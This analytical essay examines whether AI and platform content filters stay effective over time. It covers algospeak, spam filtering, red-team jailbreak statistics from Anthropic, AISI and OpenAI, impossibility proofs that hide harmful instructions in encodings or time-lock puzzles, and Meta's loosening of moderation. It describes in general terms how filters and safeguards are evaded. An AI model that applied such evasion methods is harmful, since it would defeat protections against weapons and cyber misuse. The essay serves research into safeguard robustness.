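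*Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which platforms ban terms that promote eating disorders and users invent replacements. Users also communicate through images and sounds, which a text classifier doesn't process. Some of these images were harmless until a community gave them a new meaning, so older training labels for them may now be wrong.

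These examples support the claim that users learn what platforms block and change the form of their posts. They don't show how much recall platforms lose, because outsiders can't easily count the coded posts the software missed.

In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) wrote 20 short false statements about COVID-19 and disguised each one in seven ways, at five levels, with up to about half the words disguised. They then tested whether seven language models could flag the resulting 700 statements as misinformation and, separately, whether the models could restore the original words.

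Detection fell significantly as the disguise increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and type of disguise. The type of disguise mattered more than the model. With GPT-4o-mini as the detector, about three code words were enough to get half the statements through. Altered spellings hardly helped statements evade detection, since the same model still flagged more than 80% of them at the highest level of disguise. Leetspeak may have worked against older filters, but the training data of current language models contains plenty of it.

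Code words also made the statements hardest to understand. After a single replacement, GPT-4o-mini recovered the original word only about 40% of the time. Fillies and colleagues describe the writer's aim as maximizing

U × (1 − D)

where U is the share of readers who understand the post and D is the chance that the detector flags it. The numbers in this table are made up.

| Disguise | Readers who understand (U) | Chance of a flag (D) | U × (1 − D) |
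|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| **Light** | 90% | 80% | 18% |
| **Moderate** | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| **Heavy** | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |

The moderate disguise works best, but the writer still loses 40% of the audience. A filter can therefore reduce harm even when people evade it. However, communities can learn a code, which raises U without raising D. The experiment couldn't measure this because it used language models in place of human readers. It also covered only English statements on one subject, and nobody retrained the detectors on the disguises.

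Some people who use algospeak aren't breaking the rules. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes creators who use it to avoid moderation that they consider excessive and that can reduce their income. If their posts are harmless, the disguise prevents false positives. Retraining the classifier to recognize the code may bring them back.

### Spam filters and constant repair

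Email spam filters have a longer record of facing users who adapt. Spammers misspell words and rewrite their messages to get past the filters, but email remains usable because providers keep updating them. Recipients help by marking messages as spam, which gives providers new labeled examples every day.

A filter that gets worse as users adapt can stay useful if its provider retrains it often. Suppose a newly trained filter catches 98% of spam and loses one percentage point a day as spammers adapt. It catches about 94.5% on average if the provider retrains it every week, but only about 83% if the provider retrains it every 30 days.

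The average share of messages blocked is a sensible measure for a spam filter because most spammers depend on volume. A spammer who gets only 5% of messages through loses most of the income, and recipients can delete the messages that arrive. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one good answer, and can keep trying until the filter makes a mistake.

The history of spam filtering supports the claim that fixed classifiers become less effective over time, but not the claim that filtering is pointless. Spam filtering also depends on user reports, which AI companies mostly lack.

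### What changes in a private chat

A chatbot user can test many versions of a request in private and has no reason to report one that works. The user can also explain a code to the model in the prompt, so the code doesn't have to be one that thousands of strangers will understand. This mostly removes the loss of audience that limits algospeak.

A filter that reads the whole exchange receives any explanation the user gives the model, and a probe can use the model's own processing of that explanation. A platform's classifier usually gets the post without the background that members of a community share. The claim that AI filters are "classifiers of the same kind" is the weakest step in the argument because AI filters have much better evidence available, even though the training methods are similar.

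Disguising a request to get it past a filter can also make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4, and both lowered its score on hard science questions with four options, where guessing would score about 25%. One disguise left about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other left about half. An attacker who gets through the filter may therefore receive instructions that don't work, and may not be able to tell.

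This protection isn't reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes jailbreaks that obtained forbidden information almost as accurate as an unguarded model would have given.

Concentrating on narrow targets helps the developer more consistently. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI reports that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, which its developer had concentrated on, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. An AI company can put most of its effort into a few subjects, while a platform has to recognize new coded language about dozens. However, this focus does little to prevent other kinds of misuse.

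Account bans make repeated attempts riskier. In Anthropic's tests of its production system, testers sent about 114 queries an hour on average. At that pace, the one successful tester, who reported spending 30 hours, would have sent about 3,400 queries. Cunningham and colleagues counted only testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so a typical attacker sending that many queries would set off the filter at least 170 times. The same number of ordinary queries, with a flag rate of 0.05%, would set it off about twice.

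The testers could ignore this difference because nobody would ban them. A real attacker would need many accounts or would have to work very slowly. But a virologist's account could produce a similar number of flags, so the company would still have to work out which accounts belong to attackers.

### Anthropic's red-team results

Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack four versions of the filters. They counted a serious failure when a single method of attack got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted only if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer on a list of key details.

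The table's last column gives rough 95% intervals, calculated from the counts using the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur.

| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million | Rough interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate input and output classifiers** | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| **Exchange classifier** | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1–32 |
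| **Two-stage cascade** | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
| **Production system with a probe** | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

If a test produces λ failures on average, the chance of exactly k failures is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. The production system had one failure, so the upper end of its interval is λ = 5.57, the average at which a test would produce one or no failures only 2.5% of the time. Dividing 5.57 by 0.198 million queries gives 28 failures per million. The lower end is the λ at which a test would produce one or more failures only 2.5% of the time, divided by the same number of queries.

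The intervals for the oldest and newest systems overlap between 10 and 28, so both could have the same true failure rate. A direct comparison also leaves this possible. If the two systems were equally weak, the newest would have about three of their 14 failures on average, and it would have one or none by chance about 15% of the time.

Together, the three newer systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, less than half the old system's rate. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in the newer systems' favor would occur about 4% or 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but it doesn't show how much the probe added.

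The intervals understate the uncertainty. One tester may send thousands of related queries while developing a single attack, so the queries aren't independent. Anthropic also changed the test partway through. For the last two systems, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with scoring guides, and shifted more of the reward to attacks that worked on many questions. Some of these changes probably made testers more effective, while the new rewards may have discouraged them from looking for narrower attacks.

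The time testers needed doesn't show steady progress either:

- **Separate classifiers:** Four attacks answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. They took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own estimates.
- **Exchange classifier:** One attack met that standard, after 100 hours.
- **Two-stage cascade:** No attack in the bounty program met it. The five serious failures took an average of 33 hours.
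- **Production system:** No attack met it in about 1,736 hours of testing. The one serious failure took 30 hours.

According to a footnote, expert testers outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. So when testers in a bounty program find no universal jailbreak, one may still exist, and someone else may already have found it.

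In an earlier public demonstration, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude guarded by its first Constitutional Classifiers for a week in February 2025. It did not change the classifiers during that week. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

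This fits the claim that a fixed classifier becomes less effective as people learn about it. But participants got feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone seeking a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. During a real attack, Anthropic could also investigate repeated blocks and update the classifiers. An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of testing by 183 people, but it refused far too much ordinary traffic for general use.

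### How long experts need

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the time its experts needed has varied widely. When they tested the biological safeguards on two leading models released six months apart, finding a jailbreak took ten minutes in the first test and more than seven hours in the second.

The difference arose partly because the experts found and applied an already public weakness in the ten-minute test, but had to develop a new attack in the longer one. The effort a jailbreak takes therefore depends heavily on whether somebody has published it. Once an attack is public, people with little skill may be able to use it, but the developer can also find it and train against it.

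AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained about 10% of the variation in resistance. Developers' effort on safeguards seemed to matter much more. A stronger model can be harder to protect with a filter if the model can decode disguised text that a weaker classifier can't.

Results from 2026 don't show a steady increase in the time required to develop a jailbreak. In February, AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards that took AISI six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

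According to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, AISI also found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the reported attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Some of these jailbreaks worked on long tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, so OpenAI couldn't count on disguised requests producing useless answers.

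These times measure how hard a new system is to break, not how quickly it becomes less effective after launch. A filter that takes seven hours to break at launch could remain secure for months if few capable people try, or fail on the first day if one expert publishes the method. Recall on real attacks over several months would be better evidence, but developers don't publish it.

An attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures measure the models' own refusals, and filters provide further protection.

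For this reason, OpenAI also uses automated attackers that adjust to the model's replies. It counts a defense as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test as well, even against attackers that OpenAI hadn't used in training. OpenAI also checks that old jailbreaks remain blocked, which prevents new versions from reopening known weaknesses but can't reveal unknown ones.

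### Theoretical limits on filtering

Some researchers argue that no amount of retraining could make a filter complete. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, prove a limit on filters that judge only a model's output. The proof needs three premises:

- The model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule that the user specifies.
- The user may know how to reverse the rule, but the filter has no access to it.
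- If a text is forbidden, every disguised version that the user can decode is forbidden too.

If a filter must block every coded version of the texts it forbids, it has to allow everything or nothing, because some reversible rule could turn a forbidden text into any allowed one. For example, a weather report could be weapon instructions in code, so the filter would have to block the weather report too.

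The proof allows rules that would be useless in practice. A rule that turned one particular set of instructions into one particular weather report would have to contain the instructions, so anyone who could write it wouldn't need the model. An attacker needs a general rule, but the text it produces may look strange enough for a filter to block without decoding it. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that models make mistakes when they follow complicated rules.

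An exchange classifier avoids one of the premises, because it receives the prompt in which the user explains the rule. But the explanation could be a computer program, and Glukhov and colleagues point to Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior is forbidden. The theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory, but even on real computers it is hard to determine what a program does when its author wants to hide it, a problem that makers of antivirus software also face.

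Even a filter that judged every answer correctly could fail if a user collected harmless pieces of a dangerous answer in separate conversations and knew how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues therefore want companies to treat misuse as a security problem and use access controls and user monitoring, as AI companies now do for their strongest models.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a related conclusion with time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of work to solve. A standard puzzle asks for

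r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. With r = 2, n = 33 and t = 5, the five results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can take a shortcut. They divide the exponent, 2^5 = 32, by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, keep the remainder 12, and calculate 2^12 mod 33, which is also 4. When t is in the billions and n is too large to factor, the shortcut saves the puzzle's creator almost all the work, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

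In a proof by Ball and colleagues, an attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a time-lock puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices behind an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues also prove that, for some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can separate harmful answers from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model.

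These theorems prove that such models can exist, but not that Claude or GPT-6 is one. The model in the main proof is contrived, since it is built to search for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions it finds. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, attackers stole more than $60 million through a seemingly unlikely flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

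The prompt theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals and does much less computation than the model. An activation probe does have access, so it could in principle detect the instruction after the model has decoded it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but a probe might still fail.

Neither paper estimates how long a practical attack takes to find, how much it reduces the quality of the answer, or how many accounts the attacker loses along the way. A developer can increase all three without building a perfect filter. Anthropic accepts that making a model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make successful ones take a lot of effort.

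Ball and colleagues note that researchers once proposed computational puzzles as a defense against spam. If each email required one second of computing, someone who sent 20 a day would hardly notice, but sending a million would take one computer more than 11 days. This would deter spammers because each message earns them so little. A person who needs one dangerous answer may be willing to spend weeks on it, so a similar computing requirement could stop amateurs but not a well-funded group.

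How long the filters have to hold also depends on what other models attackers can use. The cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so other developers may later release equally capable models with weaker safeguards. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can use it in practice. If strong filters delay misuse of a model's hacking ability by a year, software companies have that year to use the same ability to find and fix their own flaws.

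## Whether companies keep filters strict when incentives change

A filter that withstands attackers can still lose its effect if the company running it raises the threshold, cuts the staff who maintain it or turns it off. In January 2025, for example, Meta decided to rely much less on automated moderation of its social media platforms. Its regular reports provide several years of figures, and those published since the decision give some idea of what happened.

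### Meta's change of January 2025

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that filters that had scanned for any violation would now concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams (Fortune, 2025). Meta would wait for a user's report before acting on less severe violations, such as bullying. It would also raise the filters' thresholds to "require much higher confidence before taking down content", in Zuckerberg's words (Tech Policy Press). The company relaxed its rules on hate speech as well.

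Meta said it loosened its filters because they made too many mistakes. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, welcomed the admission and mentioned reports that the mistakes included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content, but it later objected to parts of the new hate speech policy. There was therefore a reasonable case for loosening the filters, even though the change also suited the incoming Trump administration.

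Most press coverage was about Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the United States. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told Fortune that he was more worried about the policies on harmful content, because Meta would no longer look for bullying, harassment and self-harm before someone complained. Meta would still hide content such as bullying from teenagers.

### Fewer removals and fewer mistakes

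Meta audited its automated systems and, while it worked on those that made too many mistakes, switched them off. It raised thresholds on others and sometimes required more than one review before a removal. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 75%.

Removals also fell. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter, the lowest number since 2018. Spam removals dropped from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter. Part of the drop in hateful content removals must come from the new rules, which allow some posts that Meta used to remove.

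SMEX, another digital rights group, argued that the drop in mistakes was a byproduct of looking for fewer violations. Social Media Today made the same objection. Their argument is easy to test roughly, because:

mistakes = removals × share of removals that are wrong

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide precision figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was still wrong. If two in ten had been wrong in December 2024, better accuracy would have halved mistakes, and removals would also have had to halve to produce a 75% drop in mistakes. If the share had already been one in ten, removals would have had to fall by three quarters. The calculation mixes American and worldwide figures, so it can't show exactly how much of the drop came from fewer removals and how much from better accuracy. But it suggests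 that the critics were right about at least half of the improvement, and that Meta's software and reviewers may also have become more accurate.

A company can reduce wrongful removals by loosening its filters, without making them more accurate. That may still be the right decision, depending on how much more harmful content people see as a result.

### What happened to harmful content

Meta's reading is that prevalence stayed about the same in most areas. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the main exception.

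| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Fourth, 2024** | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| **First, 2025** | About 0.09% | More people shared such content, and Meta was reducing mistakes |
| **Third, 2025** | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which affected how they labeled samples |
| **Fourth, 2025** | 0.15–0.16% | Meta adjusted its detection software |
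| **Second, 2026** | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in a year and a half. Each explanation is plausible, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from looser filters. The best evidence that they contributed is Meta's statement that violent content increased in the second quarter of 2025 because of its changes to reduce mistakes. Meta said it had taken steps to limit the increase. In the fourth quarter it partly reversed the loosening by adjusting its detection, and prevalence fell.

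Meta also found a smaller share of violations before users reported them. Social Media Today puts the decline for bullying at 20% over three quarters. This figure measures how much of the content Meta acted on was found before users reported it, so it doesn't quite support Social Media Today's conclusion that more people were seeing bullying. Facebook's prevalence figure for bullying rose only slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta attributed the rise to a spike in March.

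The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, reached a much more alarming conclusion in its June 2026 report *Safety Off*. Its researchers collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and after the change. Language models sorted the comments. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) gives the counts and reports that the sample grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million comments. The last two columns adjust for that growth.

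| | Comments before | Comments after | Per million before | Per million after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threats of violence** | 1,800 | 7,600 | 820 | 1,360 |
| **Hate** | 6,900 | 30,000 | 3,140 | 5,360 |
| **Bullying and harassment** | 15,700 | 39,900 | 7,140 | 7,130 |

The number of threats quadrupled, but their share of comments rose by about two thirds, and the share of bullying comments didn't change. The total matters more to a politician who receives the threats, but the share is better for judging the filters, and it still rose substantially in the two more serious categories.

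Besides changing its filters, Meta had begun to recommend political posts more actively, and a new administration took office in the same month. The models' classifications were only about 79% accurate. Meta questioned the report's conclusions and said its own data showed stable levels of hate speech throughout 2025. The report and Meta could both be right, since abuse of politicians can grow a great deal without much effect on an average over everything people see on Facebook.

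Ynet's account also casts doubt on whether user reports can replace software. Automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two periods, while public reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. Even if every additional report had led to a correct removal, they would have offset less than 3% of the drop.

### The European figures

Meta made its announcement with the United States in mind, but moderation also fell in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act applies. *Et kig ind i den sorte boks* (2026), a study by the Danish organization Digitalt Ansvar, found that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a report from Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, a Danish government center, cites the finding and attributes the drop to the changes Meta announced in January 2025.

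Fewer mistakes can't explain a drop of that size. If 20 of every 100 moderation actions in late 2024 were wrong and Meta had stopped making only those, actions would have fallen by 20%. Most of the other 54 would have been correct under the old rules. But some of the drop could come from changed rules or a new way of counting. The EU introduced a standard reporting format in July 2025, and the Danish center found that a change in Snapchat's reporting cut its count of user reports about child sexual exploitation and abuse from 50,000 a month to about 100.

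User reports became more important once Meta stopped looking for many violations, but Meta rarely acted on them. In the second half of 2025, Facebook took 9 moderation actions for every 100 items that EU users reported as illegal and Instagram took 19, compared with 53 for YouTube and 64 for X. Many reported posts are probably legal, which would explain some of the low rates. That explanation works less well for reports from trusted flaggers, who are experts. Facebook took 3 actions for every 100 items they reported, while TikTok took 62.

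A German field test of the law, *Recht ohne Reichweite*, found that Facebook and Instagram clearly reduced the share of illegal content they removed in 2025. In the United States, the Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism and extremism, reported to Instagram 150 accounts and 103 posts with links to white supremacist networks, designated terrorist organizations and sellers of Nazi merchandise. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts, according to Jewish Insider's *Instagram fails to remove nearly all reported extremist content after Meta moderation* (2026). The league blamed the 2025 changes. A single test can't show a decline, but this one suggests that content in Meta's severe categories could stay up even after being reported.

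The law eventually had some effect. In 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram made it confusing to report illegal content, which Meta denied (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Meta has now avoided a threatened fine by promising to make reporting easier in the EU, according to *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Stroebele Romero, 2026). This took about a year, changed the reporting tools rather than the filters, and didn't settle complaints about unjustified account suspensions. EU officials had said the case was partly about moderation that goes too far, so legal pressure doesn't always push toward stricter filters.

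Meta has also cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 in March 2026 to roughly 5,900 as it moved work to AI, according to Drecksler (2026), who writes an e-commerce newsletter. Other platforms have made cuts too. TikTok had 27 Danish-speaking moderators in 2023 and 11 in the second half of 2025. Fewer moderators may do the job equally well if the software is good enough, but they will have less time to check whether it is.

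### The closure of Perspective

A company can also abandon a filter without deciding that it was too strict. Jigsaw will shut down Perspective, its free service for scoring toxic comments, on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the decision to advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and Jigsaw's wish to work on new challenges. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service.

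These are ordinary business reasons, and newer guard models do many things that Perspective can't. But Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers had come to depend on a tool they didn't control. Because the service was free, few people had a reason to build an alternative. Nobody else can run the model once Jigsaw turns it off, so researchers won't be able to check old results by rescoring the text. Hartmann's team has saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but these can't be used to score new text.

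While the service was still running, Jigsaw also updated the model without announcing it. It had good reason to retrain the model, since slurs and coded language change, but a user who saw scores fall couldn't tell whether people had become more polite or the model had become more lenient. Any company that runs a filter on its own servers has to change it to keep it effective, and outsiders can't easily tell those changes from a quiet loosening.

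Hartmann and colleagues want a successor with numbered versions, independent audits and funding from several institutions, so that it would survive if one funder left. Meta set a precedent in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a system it had started for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons.

Developers whose chatbots rely on another company's free moderation service, such as OpenAI's, face the same risk. A downloaded guard model is safer in this respect because its maker can't withdraw it, but it will still go out of date unless someone pays to retrain it.

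Jigsaw's Perspective is a weaker guide to the filters that AI companies run on their own models. Jigsaw earned nothing from it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI use their filters so that they can sell their strongest models. The two companies are unlikely to drop those filters for lack of interest, but they may well want to make them less strict.

### Who wants looser AI filters

Advertisers pay social networks to reach the same users who see abuse there. If a platform removes too little abuse, some users may leave, and advertisers may follow. Ynet reports that moderation grew stricter between 2017 and 2024, partly because advertisers threatened boycotts.

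In an AI service, the person whose request the filter blocks is usually a customer, while anyone harmed by a request it misses is probably a stranger to the company. Commercial pressure therefore favors looser filters more consistently than it does on a platform. Customers can also switch more easily. A programmer whose request is blocked can send it to a rival's model a minute later, whereas someone who leaves Facebook loses contact with friends. Anthropic cited customers' complaints about Claude Fable 5 as one reason for the changes in the next version.

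Researchers also press companies to loosen their filters. Biologists want help with legitimate work, and outside evaluators want to test models without filters interfering. Their complaints are often justified, which makes them harder to resist than complaints about inconvenience.

In the earlier example with 53 false flags for each correct one, blocking is worthwhile for society if the misuse would be more than 53 times as harmful as a wrongful block. But suppose the company bears all the harm of wrongful blocks, through annoyed customers, and only a tenth of the harm of misuse, because most of that falls on victims who never sue it. The company would then break even only if the misuse were 530 times as harmful as a wrongful block. Blocking help with a nerve agent might be worthwhile for both society and the company. For a large part of the safety margin, where the requests are probably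 harmless, blocking might be worthwhile for society but not for the company.

Legal liability would narrow that gap by making the company pay for more of the harm. It would have less effect if victims couldn't prove that a model had helped the attacker, and this may be difficult to prove when the conversation was private and the company has deleted it.

### Who wants strict ones

The strongest reason to expect AI companies to keep their weapons filters is that one failure could kill many people and perhaps destroy the company responsible. Consistent with this, Meta loosened enforcement on bullying in 2025 but kept looking for terrorism and child sexual exploitation, so the platform record isn't evidence that companies loosen everything at once.

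Political pressure also depends on the subject. The US government has backed the platforms against the Digital Services Act, which it calls a tool of censorship, according to Tech Policy Press. Yet in June 2026, it imposed the controls that took Fable 5 offline after researchers got past the model's cybersecurity filter. A government that dislikes rules on speech may still insist on filters against hacking and weapons. Its position could change, as the politics of platform moderation did. But concern about national security seems less tied to one party than arguments about hate speech are.

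Government testing gives companies another reason to be careful, though mostly at launch. A company could pass a test in June and raise its threshold for blocking content in September, and the testers wouldn't know unless they tested again. Even before any later changes, testers can't always verify a company's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards but couldn't verify OpenAI's final repair.

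An AI company would save little money by switching its filters off. The filter that Cunningham and colleagues designed adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, while a platform can save a great deal by employing fewer reviewers. Filters cost an AI company more in lost customers and in pay for the experts who keep them accurate. A company under financial pressure might therefore leave a filter running but stop improving it, which would be harder to notice than a shutdown.

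Better technology can also give a company less reason to choose between its customers and everyone else, by reducing both the harmful content it misses and the harmless content it blocks. When Meta used language models against nudity on Facebook, for example, the prevalence of nudity fell while overall precision held steady.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft have adjusted their filters

OpenAI made its cybersecurity filters much stricter with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. But it also took steps to keep customers, such as retries on a weaker model, looser settings for vetted users, and a zero-retention option for businesses.

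For everyday content, by contrast, OpenAI has given developers more control. Developers write the policy that gpt-oss-safeguard applies, so OpenAI no longer has to decide how strict the filter should be.

Microsoft also lets customers configure its Azure filters for everyday content. Its options to send text before the check is complete, or unfiltered if the filter fails, prioritize keeping the service running over checking everything first. That is defensible for insults but would be a poor choice for instructions to make a pathogen.

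Anthropic made changes similar to OpenAI's. After complaints, it narrowed Fable 5's filters but kept its strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and it moved some specialists to verified access. In all these cases, the developer eased some of the commercial pressure by changing who gets blocked or what happens after a block. Meta had fewer ways to do this because it couldn't offer the author of a doubtful post a less capable version of Facebook, so raising the threshold was one of its main options.

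A weaker point in the AI filters is how companies define severe harm. Under Anthropic's launch rules for Fable 5, the test for finding software flaws was whether the model could find something that other widely available models couldn't. If a rival releases an equally capable model with few filters, answering the same request no longer gives an attacker anything new, and Anthropic can allow it without changing its principle. If every developer reasoned this way, each would end up about as strict as the least strict of its serious rivals. The reasoning is sound for a single company, since blocking a request achieves little when another model provides the answer, but it makes a filter's strictness depend on decisions the company doesn't control.

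### Severe harms and everyday content

Filters for severe harms will probably last longer than filters for everyday content, because they affect fewer customers and their failures are more damaging. Meta's figures offer some support. While Meta was removing fewer hateful posts, its reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house rose from over 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to over 2.6 million in the fourth. The rise could reflect more abuse as well as better detection, but it gives no sign that Meta had cut back on detecting child exploitation.

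A company can keep a severe category on its priority list and still enforce the rule badly, though. In early 2025, a bug reduced Facebook's enforcement against organized hate, which its policy on dangerous organizations covers. The Anti-Defamation League's test also included content linked to designated terrorist groups, and Instagram left up nearly everything the League reported.

Feedback is also weaker when the harm is rare. When Meta loosened its filters on violent content, that content became more prevalent within months, and the company could respond. An AI company that loosened a filter against biological weapons might see fewer complaints and no attacks for years, even if the change was unsafe. It would have a stronger motive than Meta to keep the filter strict, but much less evidence for judging whether it had loosened the filter too far.

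Developers could test whether a filter has become less strict by keeping a fixed set of attacks and a fixed set of harmless questions, and running both whenever they change the filter. The results would show whether a drop in false alarms came from a better classifier or just a higher threshold. Outside testers would need to withhold some of the attacks from the developer, who could otherwise train on them, and keep adding new ones.

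The most informative period would be the months after a rival releases an equally strong model with fewer blocks. If a developer then loosened its filters on insults and routine programming but still stopped the same share of weapons requests, that would be good evidence that the severity of the harm keeps a filter strict. If it also began to miss more weapons requests, commercial pressure would be the better explanation, unless the company had decided that the rival's model made its own filter pointless. Telling those two reasons apart would require a dated record of each change to the rules and thresholds, with the reason for it. Developers currently publish only part of that record.
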